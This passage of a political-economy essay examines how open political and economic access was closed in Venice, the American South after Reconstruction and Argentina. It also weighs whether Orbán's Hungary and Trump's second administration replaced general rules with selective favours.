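Hitler and his regime fell together in 1945, so nobody can say whether the closure would have outlasted him. Fung and his co-editors count Germany among the clear cases in which democracy returned only after an outside power won a war and installed a new structure. In the western zones the Allies also removed institutions that had resisted open access since the nineteenth century, including the cartels, the Prussian state and the old military leadership. We therefore cannot know whether Germany would have reopened without the Allies.

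The economic causes are just as hard to separate. Germany owed reparations whose final amount remained unsettled for years, its railways and central bank were under foreign control, and the collapse of world trade hurt it more than most countries. Reckendrees finds it easy to imagine the republic surviving into the second half of the century without reparations, protectionism and the Depression, but he doesn't think these pressures caused the collapse by themselves. Britain, France and the United States stayed open through the Depression, but they had been open for at least half a century by then. The comparison therefore can't show whether Germany failed because it was poor and in debt or because its institutions were new.

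Japan partly supports Reckendrees's account of business. The chapter on Japan in *When Democracy Breaks* describes how the army gained a veto over governments after 1932, and how big business, landlords and the mass media gave up influence in return for benefits such as contracts in occupied Manchuria. Elections continued for several years, and the parties merged into a single organisation only in 1940. But Japan's party governments, like Weimar Germany's, were young and faced the world slump.

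Fung and colleagues compared eleven democratic breakdowns, from ancient Athens to Venezuela, and found no single decisive factor. All eleven democracies had experienced political violence, intense polarisation and the rise of antidemocratic politicians beforehand. They chose only democracies that broke down, so their comparison does not measure how many others had the same problems and survived.

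If Weimar Germany was open for even four years, then free incorporation, independent courts and competing parties do not guarantee that businesses will defend open politics. But we cannot infer from this one case how often such failures happen, or how likely one would be in a rich democracy that has been open for a century. A country with long-established institutions that closed without a lost war or a depression would be better evidence on that.

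## Closures in Venice, the American South and Argentina

Germany closed after a lost war and during a depression. Venice closed around 1300, when trade was making many of its people rich. White Democrats closed politics to Black citizens in the American South between the 1870s and the 1900s, and Argentina's closure began with a military coup in 1930. None of these places had been fully open, so none is a clear case of reversion. But in each, people who had access took it from others, and we can ask who they were, what force they used, which rights became privileges and how long the closure lasted.

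### Venice, 1297 to 1323

Until 1032 most doges, the heads of state in Venice, came from three families, and then the city's merchants stopped them from naming their own successors. In 1172, after a naval expedition against Byzantium failed, a mob killed the Doge, and leading families created an elected parliament, the Great Council. Twenty years later the Doge could do almost nothing without its approval. *International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) argues that long-distance trade drove these changes by making a large group of merchants rich enough to demand a share of power.

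A partnership called the colleganza let people without money join this trade. An investor who stayed in Venice put up the capital, and a travelling merchant traded with it abroad. The merchant usually kept a quarter of any profit, while the investor took the rest and bore any loss. In August 1199 Zaccaria Stagnario, whose grandfather had been a slave, took 300 pounds of Venetian pennies to Constantinople on these terms. A good voyage could double the money, which would have earned him 75 pounds without investing any of his own. By 1207 he held public office in Constantinople and was investing in other people's voyages.

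Money from long-distance trade led to political power. Puga and Trefler traced 8,178 names on the Great Council's membership lists from 1261 to 1296. Of the 162 families with seats at the start, 47 had none by the mid-1290s, while 50 new families had entered, most of them from long-distance trade. Even the Falier family, which had produced two doges, fell from 6th to 17th in number of seats.

Venice was open only by medieval standards, though. Twenty-one families held half of the council's seats in the 1260s, and some of the trade that made newcomers rich was in slaves. In the terms used by North and his co-authors, Venice was probably a mature limited access order with unusually easy entry. Its closure is a well-documented example of a rich group restricting existing access, but it doesn't show whether an open access order can revert.

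Between 1286 and 1296 wealthy families proposed four motions to control entry to the council, all of which failed. A fifth passed on 28 February 1297. Anyone who had sat in the council during the previous four years could return with the support of 12 members of the Council of Forty, a body that older families controlled. Entry was much harder for outsiders, and the council made it harder still in 1298, 1300 and 1307. From 1319 a new member had to prove that a paternal ancestor had sat in the council, and in 1323 the council limited seats to men whose fathers and grandfathers had held them.

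Puga and Trefler's counts imply that at least 35 of the 50 newcomer families still had seats in 1323, so most newcomers gained from closing the council to others, as the old families did.

Puga and Trefler explain the timing with a model of who would win a revolt. Council members have an advantage because they control the state's forces, and they win if their number multiplied by that advantage exceeds the number of people with a reason to fight them. Those people are mainly families of middling wealth, who might have got in if the council had stayed open. Suppose, using invented figures, that each member counts for three outsiders. If council families are 8 percent of the population and middling families are 30 percent, the rebels win by 30 to 24. If trade raises the council families to 11 percent and leaves 28 percent in the middle, the council wins by 33 to 28. Families that could not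 close the council in 1286 might therefore have been able to do so a decade later.

Closing trade is harder, because it also hurts poor people who hope to do what Stagnario did. In this example, the other 89 percent of the population would all have a reason to fight the council, which has a strength of 33 because each member counts for three outsiders. The council would have to admit new families until it made up 25 percent of the population, when the two sides would be equally strong. A ruling group with stronger forces has to share with fewer people. If each member counted for nine outsiders, the original 11 percent could close trade without admitting anyone.

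Venice's Great Council admitted new families as it grew from about 415 members before 1297 to around 950 in 1323. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none in the mid-1290s.

The closure in Venice also needed force. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and eleven associates got into the council chamber, apparently planning to kill several members, while armed supporters waited outside. Someone overheard them talking about the plot, and the government executed all twelve that night. In June 1310 an armed rising failed after a defector revealed it and a storm cut off communication between the two groups of rebels. Within a month the government set up the Council of Ten, a secret body that hunted down the rebels. The Ten created their own police force in 1319, and in 1355 they quickly put down the Doge's attempt to overthrow the Great Council.

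After closing politics to outsiders, the nobles began to restrict trade. In the 1320s the state took over the galleys that carried the most valuable goods, such as silk and spices, and auctioned the right to run each voyage. Only nobles could bid. A law of 1324 forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their own assessed wealth, which would probably have stopped the young Stagnario.

To measure the effect, Puga and Trefler examined 381 surviving colleganza contracts. Commoners, meaning people whose families had no council seat from 1261 onwards, took part in 51 percent of the contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27 percent of those from 1310 to 1323, and only one of the 34 from 1324 to 1342. The last figure is less reliable because all 34 contracts come from a single notary, although commoners appear in 7 of the same notary's 44 contracts from the years just before 1324. Commoners could still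 trade bulk goods on less profitable routes.

The hereditary council lasted until the republic fell in 1797, but the gains soon became concentrated among a few of its members. Between 1495 and 1529 twelve families held half of the shares in the galley trade and were able to fix prices. In 1506 one merchant told his son, who was running a galley, to agree with the other operators to push down the price of wool in Valencia and then push it up in Venice. Many other nobles became poor, and the state set aside government jobs for them, partly to keep them from revolting.

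Closure did not quickly make Venice poor. Nobles moved into other activities, and by the mid-1500s industry had overtaken shipping as the main source of growth. If closing trade reduced output, the loss came slowly enough for the ruling families to ignore it. Historians cannot separate any such loss from the effects of plague and the wars with Genoa in the fourteenth century.

Some historians attribute the revolts to personal grievances or clan feuds instead of the closure, and an older tradition holds that the nobles governed in everyone's interest and that little changed in 1297. Puga and Trefler built their model to fit a history they already knew, so the fit isn't independent evidence for the model.

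### The American South after Reconstruction

After the American Civil War, the Union army occupied the defeated southern states during Reconstruction, which ended in 1877. Constitutional amendments freed the slaves and gave Black men the vote. Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, reports that about three quarters of eligible Black men voted in Louisiana and South Carolina in 1876. In 1868, 74 of South Carolina's 128 legislators were Black. But these rights were only a few years old, and they depended on soldiers from outside the region.

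The closure started with violence. As the army withdrew in the 1870s, the Ku Klux Klan and the White Leagues attacked and threatened Black voters, and by 1877 Democrats, then the party of white rule, controlled every former Confederate state. But the closure was still incomplete. Eleven Black Republicans from the South served in Congress between 1877 and 1901, and in the 1880s opponents of the Democratic leadership won between a third and a half of the vote in elections for governor. Democrats had to repeat fraud and intimidation at each election, and federal prosecutors could still charge them.

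That risk faded in the 1890s. Democrats in Congress blocked a bill in 1890 that would have increased federal supervision of elections, and in 1894 they repealed the laws prosecutors had used to bring their cases. Republicans, by then more interested in northern business and foreign policy, did not stop them. Southern states could now write exclusion into their laws and constitutions without fearing federal intervention.

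Some closures combined force and law. In November 1898 armed white men in Wilmington, North Carolina, overthrew an elected city government in which Black and white politicians shared office. They killed Black residents and drove others out of the city. Two years later the state adopted a literacy test and a poll tax.

A poll tax was usually no more than two dollars, but voters often had to pay it six to nine months before the election, and in some states they had to pay for every year they had missed. Literacy tests required people to read or write a passage of the state or national constitution. Louisiana also had a grandfather clause, the text of which History Matters reproduces. It let a man register if he or an ancestor had been entitled to vote in 1867, before Black men could vote there. Like the Venetian law of 1319, it made a political right depend on a person's ancestors.

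Louisiana's constitution of 1898 required all voters to register again. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal charity, puts the number of registered Black voters before the constitution at 130,000. 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898* reports that the rolls held 125,437 white voters and 5,320 voters of colour by 1900, and only 598 voters of colour in 1922.

These rules also gave officials discretion, which can turn a right into a selective privilege even when the statute applies to everyone. Louisiana's Understanding Clause let a registrar decide whether an applicant had understood a passage of the constitution. According to PoliSciData's summary of *Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White, 2021), Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in parishes that used the clause, while white registration hardly changed.

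Black citizens lost other rights along with the vote. Officials chose jurors from the voter rolls, so people who could not register could not serve. Louisiana's constitution also allowed verdicts without a unanimous jury so that white jurors could outvote a few Black ones. The head of the convention's judiciary committee praised this rule for helping "to establish the supremacy of the white race in this State". Because the courts and police did so little to protect Black workers, Naidu notes, employers could offer them personal protection in place of higher wages. A worker's safety depended on staying in favour with a particular landowner, much as a client in a limited access order depends on a patron.

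The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1949 that the Southern laws restricting voting merely confirmed what violence and fraud had already achieved. Naidu tested this by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These counties usually have similar soil, crops and racial attitudes, so if their voting starts to differ after only one of the two states passes a law, the law is a likely cause. He estimates that each poll tax or literacy test lowered turnout by 8 to 22 percent and raised the Democratic share of the vote by 1 to 7 percent. If so, the laws stopped many people who had kept voting despite the violence.

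The number of teachers per child in Black schools also fell by 10 to 23 percent, with no significant change in white schools. The Black population of the affected counties fell by about 4 percent. Land values per acre rose by about 3.5 percent even though there were fewer people to work the land, and Naidu thinks lower taxes were the main reason.

He then used census records to estimate how readily Black workers moved when incomes changed, and calculated that losing 4 percent of the population was equivalent to a 19 percent fall in Black workers' income. Other versions of the calculation give 15 to 41 percent. Land prices reflect the gain to a buyer who only just finds farming worthwhile. Larger landowners gained more, so he multiplied the 3.5 percent rise in land prices by about 3.4 to estimate an average gain of 12 percent for landowners.

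The estimates for voting and schools are more reliable than those for land and migration. When Naidu used all southern counties instead of only those on state borders, the effects on turnout and schools were similar, but the effect on land values was half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the Black share of the population did not fall. He thinks the border comparison removes other influences better, but the income figures depend on that judgement and on several assumptions in his model.

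Landowners seem to have gained the most. *Slavery, Reconstruction, and Bureaucratic Capacity in the American South* (2020) argues that wealthy southerners built coalitions with poorer whites, based on racial status, to weaken the state's ability to tax. Poorer whites received less in return. Some lost their own votes through the poll tax and the literacy test, and Naidu finds little sign that their schools improved.

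The closure lasted about seventy years. The Supreme Court upheld the voting restrictions, according to the National Park Service's *Woman Suffrage in the Southern States*. With few Black voters left, white elites controlled the region's seats in Congress and could block federal action. In 1963, the federal judge Wisdom still described "a wall" in *United States v. State of Louisiana* between registered voters and the eligible Black citizens Louisiana kept off the rolls. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 brought federal officials back to supervise registration.

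Throughout this period, most white Americans could found companies, form parties and sue the government. They had little selfish reason to resist, as in Weingast's game when the victims are always the same minority. The United States stayed partly closed for two generations, neither recovering quickly nor closing to everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a "missing middle" between open and limited access orders. A defender of the framework could treat the southern states as a limited access order inside an open country, but then a country's overall classification is a poor guide to how safe any particular group in it is.

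### Argentina, 1930 to 1955

Argentina was a rich country in the early twentieth century. In 1929 Argentines owned more cars than the people of any other country in the Southern Hemisphere, according to CCCOnline's *Argentina*, a textbook chapter. Men had voted by secret ballot since 1912. Alston and Gallo (2009), in *Electoral Fraud, the Rise of Peron and Demise of Checks and Balances*, think the country was moving towards open democracy but "never finished the transition". Argentina is therefore an example of a failed transition to open access rather than the reversal of a completed one.

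In 1930 General José Félix Uriburu overthrew the elected president, Hipólito Yrigoyen. Elections resumed, but Conservatives in the Pampas, the rich farming region around Buenos Aires, kept power through fraud. Alston and Gallo stress that neither the president, Congress nor the courts stopped the fraud. Argentines still had a constitutional right to vote, but the government counted their votes honestly only when that suited the people in power.

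Another coup, in 1943, brought Colonel Juan Perón into government, and he won the presidential election of 1946. Alston and Gallo attribute much of his support to the decade of unchecked fraud. This is plausible, since voters whom the old institutions had failed to protect had little reason to defend those institutions against a popular leader. But Perón had also improved wages and benefits as labour secretary, which could explain many of the same votes. To separate the two explanations, one could test whether districts with the worst fraud turned to him more than otherwise similar districts did.

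Perón's majority in Congress then impeached most of the Supreme Court, and by 1947 he had a court of his own choosing. Property owners can enforce their rights against the government only if judges can rule against it without losing their jobs, and Argentine judges could now see that they might lose theirs.

The damage to the Supreme Court outlasted Perón. When the army overthrew him in 1955, the new government removed the justices as well. Gallo and Alston write that successive military and civilian governments appointed their own justices to achieve their political goals. Each group that won power used the precedent against the last group's appointees. The loss of an independent court therefore counts as a lasting closure under the test that a change must survive the leader who made it, even though control of the government kept changing hands.

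The evidence on property is weaker than the evidence on judges. Argentina had high inflation, recurring coups and changing trade policies in the following decades, and any of these could have discouraged investors even if they gave no thought to the Supreme Court. Records of owners' lawsuits against the government before and after 1947 would be better evidence.

The army's role was large but often indirect, as soldiers decided who could govern and then mostly left civilians to decide how. *The Peronist Revolution and Its Ambiguous Legacy* describes the army under Perón as "only a silent partner" in a regime it had done much to install, a role it had also played during the fraudulent elections of the 1930s.

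### Orders ended by conquest

Foreign armies have also ended fairly open orders. Macedon defeated Athens in 322 BC, put a garrison in its harbour and limited citizenship to people with enough property, which took political rights from more than half of the citizens. Germany defeated France in 1940, and the French parliament voted full powers to Marshal Pétain, whose Vichy government abolished competitive politics and barred Jews from public office and many professions. These cases are weak evidence about internal decay, because no one claims that competition and free organisation stop a foreign army. Athens kept slaves and gave women no political rights, so it was open only to a minority. Vichy is a little more informative, since French politicians wrote its laws and some had disliked the republic for years. But the German victory gave them their chance, and France became an open order again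 after the Allies drove out the Germans in 1944.

### What started the closures

| | Venice | American South | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who closed access | The Great Council's richer families | White Democrats, with landowners gaining most | The army and Conservatives, then Perón |
| Force | Executions and a secret police, mostly after the first vote | Paramilitary violence before and alongside the laws | Coups in 1930 and 1943 |
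| Rights that became privileges | Council seats and the galley trade | Voting, jury service and personal safety | An honestly counted vote and an independent court |
| How long it lasted | Until 1797 | Until the 1960s | Repeated for decades after 1930 |

If concentrated force causes closures, it should precede them. It did in Argentina, where the army removed an elected president before the Conservatives began rigging elections. In Venice, the secret police came after the vote that closed the council. The council already controlled the state's forces, but it created most of its repressive institutions in response to revolts that the closure seems to have provoked.

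The South fits neither pattern. Many local armed groups used violence before the laws closed access, whereas the Union army, the most concentrated force in the country, had opened it. Black southerners lost their rights when the federal government stopped using its power and left them to their state governments. Anyone who worries only about a strong national government would have missed this case.

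The interests of the rich do not fully explain the closures either. Some wealthy Venetians wanted to close the council in 1286, and many southern landowners wanted to end Black voting from the start. The Venetians succeeded only once their opponents had become too weak to stop them, and the landowners only once the federal government had stopped trying to prevent it. In all three places, a group that stood to gain from closure already existed, and a change in who could or would use force helped decide when it succeeded. Employers in Weimar Germany also wanted to weaken the unions before anyone with power was willing to do it for them.

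Allies also mattered. The Venetian council had to double its membership, and southern Democrats appealed to poorer whites while restricting their votes. Argentina's Conservatives never built a broad enough coalition, and within a few years of the 1943 coup they had lost control of the government to Perón. A closure seems to last longer when its leaders have enough supporters to make resistance hopeless, or enough force to hold power without that support.

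These patterns come from cases that scholars chose because access closed. Rich merchants ran many medieval cities, and many countries had coups or rigged elections in the 1930s. If most of those places kept the access they had, or soon regained it, then a wealthy group with an advantage in force is a poor predictor of closure, however often it appears in cases of closure. Three examples are not enough to estimate how often access closes or to tell which of their shared features mattered.

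Comparisons within the cases help a little in explaining the causes of closure. Venice's council rejected four motions for closure before accepting it. Kentucky had been a slave state too, but Naidu describes it as the only state without voting restrictions, and in 1881 its voters approved equal school spending for Black and white children. Studying why Kentucky differed from its neighbours might reveal more about the causes of closure than another history of a state that closed. Naidu's border comparisons measure the effects of the laws but don't explain why some states passed them and others did not.

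None of the three had been a rich democracy with equal rights for several generations. National income seems to be strongly related to whether democracies survive, so judging how far these cases apply to such countries requires records that also include the democracies that stayed open.

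## Hungary since 2010 and the United States since 2025

In Germany, Venice, the American South and Argentina, the people who closed access used armed force at some stage. Critics argue that two elected governments, Viktor Orbán's in Hungary (2010 to 2026) and Donald Trump's second administration in the United States (since January 2025), have replaced general rules with individual favours without relying on mass violence. Neither case is a completed reversion, since Hungarian voters removed Orbán in April 2026 and American judges have ruled against Trump many times.

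Hungary may never have been an open access order. It had been a democracy for only twenty years when Orbán took power, and it was much poorer than most of the countries North and his co-authors had in mind. The United States is the more important test, because by their account it had been open for well over a century.

### How Orbán's party changed the rules

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 percent of the vote in 2010, which gave it two thirds of the seats in parliament. A two-thirds majority can change Hungary's constitution on its own, so a single election gave Fidesz control over the rules that were supposed to limit it. It passed a new constitution in 2011. It also enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, chose the new judges without needing opposition support, and stopped the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws. Fidesz argued that voters had given it a mandate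 to replace a constitution first written under communism.

The economic changes were less visible, because anyone could still register a company. According to *Hungary's Magyar vows accountability for Orbán era while holding firm on migration* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Orbán's government enriched allied businessmen largely through state contracts funded by the European Union. The best-known beneficiary was Lőrinc Mészáros, a former gas fitter from Orbán's home village, who became Hungary's richest man.

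Prosecutors are now investigating some of these contracts. They allege that a former development minister, Miklós Seszták, and the former head of the state's asset management company improperly gained about 11 billion forints (€30 million), according to Sega's *В Унгария конфискуваха активи за над 24 млн. евро*. Seszták denies any crime. A conviction would be weaker evidence of reversion than proof that the government designed tenders so that only its allies could win, because secret bribery also occurs in open access orders.

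The media provide a clearer example. In 2018 businessmen close to the government donated hundreds of newspapers, websites and radio stations to a single new foundation. The government then declared the merger to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority. Other media mergers still had to pass that review, so the exemption was a selective privilege in the strict sense.

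Taxes are harder to classify, because a tax that rises with company size is a general rule even if the people who wrote it had one company in mind. From 2010 the government imposed special taxes on banks, energy companies, telecoms firms and large retailers, and in 2014 it added a tax on advertising. The laws did not name any company, but the advertising tax rose with revenue to a top rate of 40 percent, which fell mainly on one foreign-owned broadcaster, RTL Klub. The government said that bigger companies should carry more of the burden. In 2021 the EU's highest court rejected the European Commission's argument that the tax gave unlawful state aid to smaller companies.

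### The four questions in Orbán's Hungary

Many of ordinary Hungarians' rights still came from general rules, which is the first criterion of the test. Individual decisions mattered most for companies that depended on the state for contracts, advertising or permission to merge.

Events after the election suggest how easily the government could have withdrawn those favours. Mediaworks, which ran the foundation's outlets, had relied partly on state advertising. Within two months of Orbán's defeat, about 400 of its journalists were losing their jobs, according to Newstream's *To, co drželo Orbána u moci 16 let, se zhroutilo*, and its main daily paper was becoming a weekly. Mediaworks blamed changing reading habits. That may be part of the explanation, but a publisher with ordinary advertisers would rarely shrink so quickly after a change of government.

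Courts gave people some protection against the government, but less than before 2010. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, says that Orbán filled the Constitutional Court with loyalists. The EU's courts remained independent of him, but his government sometimes ignored their rulings. In 2024 the EU's highest court fined Hungary $225 million, plus $1.1 million a day, for not complying with a 2020 judgment on asylum.

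Outsiders could still organise, though on worse terms. Hungary fell from 23rd to 74th in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index between 2010 and 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat*. Orbán's government denied pressuring the media. Several independent news sites survived, often on reader donations, and their reports on alleged corruption helped shape the 2026 campaign.

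### The election of April 2026

The opposition party Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, contested its first national parliamentary election on 12 April 2026. It won 53.18 percent of the party-list vote, against 38.61 percent for Fidesz and its ally, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). Turnout was a record 79.6 percent. In the final count, Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats and Fidesz's alliance won 52, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026). Orbán conceded defeat on election night.

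Tisza owed its two-thirds majority to an electoral system that rewards the winning party, as *Elections in Hungary* (Gizińska, 2026) points out. Fidesz had written that system and benefited from it in three elections. In 2026 the system gave Tisza the same power that Fidesz had won in 2010 with almost the same share of the vote.

The size of Tisza's majority mattered. Only two thirds of parliament can change the constitution and about 60 laws on key institutions, according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026). With only 120 seats, Tisza could have passed a budget, but Orbán's appointees would have kept their posts and could have blocked many of its reforms. Hungary shows that voters can reverse a partial closure while elections still decide who governs, but it doesn't show that a narrow win would have been enough.

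Some of Orbán's system collapsed before the new government acted. TV2, the most popular channel, fired its news director and cancelled its main news programme, and state television began to interview more opposition politicians within a week of the vote. The journalists and owners involved had presumably supported Orbán partly because they expected him to stay in power. Weingast's coordination game allows for changes this abrupt, since expectations can change overnight.

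Magyar's government dismantled other parts deliberately. It closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's opponents saw as a tool for intimidating critics, and applied to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates crimes involving EU money. In May the EU announced it would release about $18.4 billion it had frozen under Orbán.

### Repair by exceptional measures

On 13 July parliament voted 139 to 6 for a constitutional amendment that ended President Tamás Sulyok's term, while Fidesz boycotted the session. CNA's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* reports the government's argument that Sulyok had failed to resist Orbán's antidemocratic measures and could now obstruct reform. The amendment also restored a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of them, including the court's president, according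 to Adevărul's *Parlamentul ungar votează demiterea președintelui numit în timpul guvernării Viktor Orbán*.

Sulyok had asked the Constitutional Court in June whether parliament could pass a law aimed at one person. Seven judges withdrew because they had a personal interest in the case, so the court could not hear it. He signed the amendment while stating his objections, as Népszava's *Az Európai Bizottság figyeli Magyarország tevékenységét a jogállamiság helyreállítására* reported.

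The amendment also bars anyone who has sat in parliament for twelve years, or won a seat in three elections, from standing again. The rule is general and will eventually affect Tisza's members too, but for now it mainly affects Fidesz, which had governed for sixteen years, while most of Tisza's members are new. The Fidesz politician Balázs Hidvéghi, in Infostart's *amit a Tisza Párt tett, az objektív mérce szerint nem védhető* (2026), called the measures political revenge and objected most strongly to counting terms that members had already served.

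Fidesz was not a neutral critic, but others objected too. Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* reports that Human Rights Watch said the changes recalled the Fidesz era and that Amnesty International said Sulyok was entitled to a fair procedure. András Baka thought Magyar's approach was justified if it led to a new constitutional order. Orbán's government had cut short Baka's own term as president of the Supreme Court after he criticised its judicial reforms.

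Baka's condition seems right. A government that leaves loyalists of the old regime in every court may not be able to restore impartial law. But removing them risks the cycle of purges that Argentina's Supreme Court went through after 1955. If a future Fidesz government removes Tisza's judges in turn, Orbán's changes to Hungarian politics will outlast his defeat.

The new asset recovery office raises a similar problem. Mondaq's *Hungarian Parliament Establishes The National Asset Protection And Recovery Office* (2026) explains that it must investigate any company that got at least 75 percent of its revenue from public money in any of the past five years. This rule is impersonal, since a builder with 10 billion forints in revenue, 8 billion of it from state tenders, would be investigated whoever owned it. But the office can put a supervisor in a company who must countersign its property deals,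 and companies cannot directly challenge its investigations in the administrative courts, except for fines. Parliament later added safeguards, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Parliament Adds Safeguards to Asset Recovery Office* (2026).

By early December three former ministers and Orbán's younger brother had been taken into custody, according to 24hod.sk's *Nová šéfka protikorupčného úradu chce rozložiť systém vybudovaný Orbánom* (2026). Orbán denies wrongdoing and calls the anti-corruption office an instrument of political persecution. Its head, Anna Unger, replies that a country cannot have fair political competition if people keep wealth they acquired illegally. Both concerns are reasonable. The prospect of prison may deter leaders from closing access, but it also gives those who have already closed it a reason to stay in office. Orbán left anyway, but leaders elsewhere may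 be less willing to leave after seeing what happened to his colleagues.

Control of the media has not become fully impersonal either. Novinky's *V Maďarsku končí web nakloněný Orbánovi* (2026) reports that in September the finance minister ordered the dismissal of the head of the company behind the pro-Orbán news site Mandiner, who also edited the site. Magyar had promised that government and opposition would negotiate who leads state broadcasting. Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) argues that a reform announced in November guarantees the state media's independence on paper but also centralises control over them.

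### Trump's orders against law firms

Trump does not have the votes in Congress to rewrite the American constitution. He has governed largely through executive orders, which instruct federal agencies without a congressional vote. He issued 143 in the first 100 days of his second term, whereas presidents had averaged 46 a year over the previous five decades. The count exaggerates the change, because some of the orders were little more than press releases. But using executive orders to punish named opponents broke with precedent.

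In early 2025 Trump issued executive orders against several large law firms. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and WilmerHale had employed Robert Mueller, who investigated Trump's first campaign. The orders suspended the security clearances of the firms' lawyers, directed agencies to end contracts and barred employees from federal buildings. Without access to those buildings, lawyers can't easily meet the officials their clients need to persuade. Several firms told the courts that the orders would effectively bankrupt them.

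Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey sued, and each won before a different judge. At least nine other firms made deals to avoid similar orders, according to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*. They promised free legal work, which the White House valued at nearly $1 billion, for causes it supported.

The Justice Department told the appeals court in March 2026 that it was dropping its appeals, then reversed itself within a day. It argues that the president may act against racial discrimination and national security risks at law firms, and that the lower courts intruded on his constitutional powers. At the hearing in May, the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that nobody can represent clients properly while "walking on eggshells for fear of reprisals" (WTOP, *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them*, 2026).

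The government's argument is strongest on security clearances, which American judges have long been reluctant to review. Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* reports that Judge Cornelia Pillard asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represents a Republican. The government's lawyer agreed that no court could review such a decision, and named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the remedies. If the court accepts this, clearances will by definition be selective privileges under a president of either party.

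The rulings so far also leave the deals in place. Masnick (2026) reports in *paul weiss*, a hostile commentary named after one of the firms that settled, that by July 2026 the deals were causing new disputes with Trump. He cites reporting by the legal writer David Lat that large firms are mostly missing from lawsuits against the administration. They may have other reasons for staying out, such as clients who want good relations with the government. But if fear is the reason, the orders are still working despite the rulings against them, because people need a willing lawyer to enforce a right against the government.

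This is close to Weingast's problem of resisting alone. Each firm could expect competitors to take its clients if it fought and they settled. Four firms fought anyway and won, which made resistance look safer, but by then the other nine had signed deals. In November 2026 a federal judge ordered the White House to hand over records about the orders and the deals (Knezevich, 2026, *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals*).

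### Tariffs, steel and broadcasters

Governments can grant favours by exempting companies from tariffs. In April 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country, and within days he exempted smartphones and computers. In August, Apple promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States, and Trump said that companies building there would not pay his planned tariff on chips. His administration argues that tariffs are meant to bring factories back, so companies that build factories should not have to pay them. That would be a defensible general rule if Congress wrote it into law with a threshold any company could meet, but without such a law, small importers lack the access to the president that Apple has.

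Trump's personal grievances also influenced tariff rates. He punished Brazil with tariffs for prosecuting its former president, and Canada for advertisements about Ronald Reagan's support for free trade. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency law behind his broadest tariffs did not authorise tariffs. He then turned to other laws, so the ruling limited his discretion but did not end it.

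The government's hold over US Steel is more durable. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the government required a "golden share", which carries no ordinary ownership but lets its holder veto certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. The administration says this protects a strategic industry from decisions made abroad, and governments in other rich countries have held similar shares. Unusually, the company's charter gives the powers to Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. A steelworker in Illinois may well be glad of the veto, but managers who need one man's consent to close a plant have a strong reason to keep him happy on other matters too. The government has since taken stakes in chip companies and shares of chip revenue.

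Broadcasters are vulnerable to government pressure because they need federal approval for licences and mergers. Trump sued CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election. Many lawyers thought the case was weak, but CBS's owner, Paramount, paid $16 million to settle it in July 2025, while regulators were reviewing its planned merger. They approved the merger later that month. Paramount said the two matters were unrelated, and nobody has published proof of a bargain.

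In September 2025 ABC suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel after the head of the broadcasting regulator publicly threatened action over his remarks. The regulator defended the threat by saying that broadcasters use public airwaves and must serve the public interest. ABC brought Kimmel back within a week after viewers and performers protested. A broadcaster in a limited access order could not have reversed its decision so easily.

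The administration has also helped TikTok by not enforcing a law against it. Congress required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law while he arranged a sale, which left the app dependent on his goodwill.

### Personal rule or a strong presidency

Some critics see a single pattern in these measures. In *Distributional Foundations of Democratic Backsliding*, Leonard compares the United States with Latin American countries and argues that it must choose between a new social-democratic settlement and "neo-patrimonialism", in which a leader runs the state as his own property and rewards loyalty with public resources. Leonard's main comparison is with Venezuela, where Hugo Chávez won a free election in 1998 after openly promising to remake the constitution, then dismissed disloyal judges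 and filled the state oil company with people he trusted. Trump also campaigned openly on much of what he later did.

Leonard thinks stagnant living standards made American voters willing to take the risk. He calculates that an adult living alone in Columbus, Ohio, a city with average prices, needed $46,634 a year for basic expenses, while the median American earned $42,220. The argument is suggestive, but many countries have had hard times without electing such leaders. He also gives no good reason why only two outcomes are possible. The United States could continue for years with a stronger presidency and working elections.

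The administration's supporters argue from the constitution, which gives "the executive power" to the president. Under a theory that conservatives have developed since the 1980s, this means that every federal official answers to him, and voters can remove him if they dislike the results. Earlier presidents also used orders to set conditions on federal contracts, such as Franklin Roosevelt's ban on racial discrimination by defence companies. These are serious arguments for presidential control over general policy, but they are much less convincing as a defence of orders against particular law firms, because Roosevelt's condition applied to every defence contractor on the same terms.

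The Supreme Court has accepted part of the administration's theory. Its decisions in 2026 significantly expanded presidential authority, according to Law360's *The Year Donald Trump Won Big At The High Court*. But judges have gone on refusing Trump in particular cases:

- In August the federal appeals court in Washington blocked him from freezing $20 billion in clean-energy grants, overturning an earlier decision by a panel of its own judges, as Foretek (2026), in *DC Circ. Upholds Injunction Forcing EPA To Fund Clean Energy*, reported.
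- Three days later the same court upheld a block on his new White House ballroom because Congress had not approved it, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Trump Needs Congress' OK To Build Ballroom, DC Circ. Says*.
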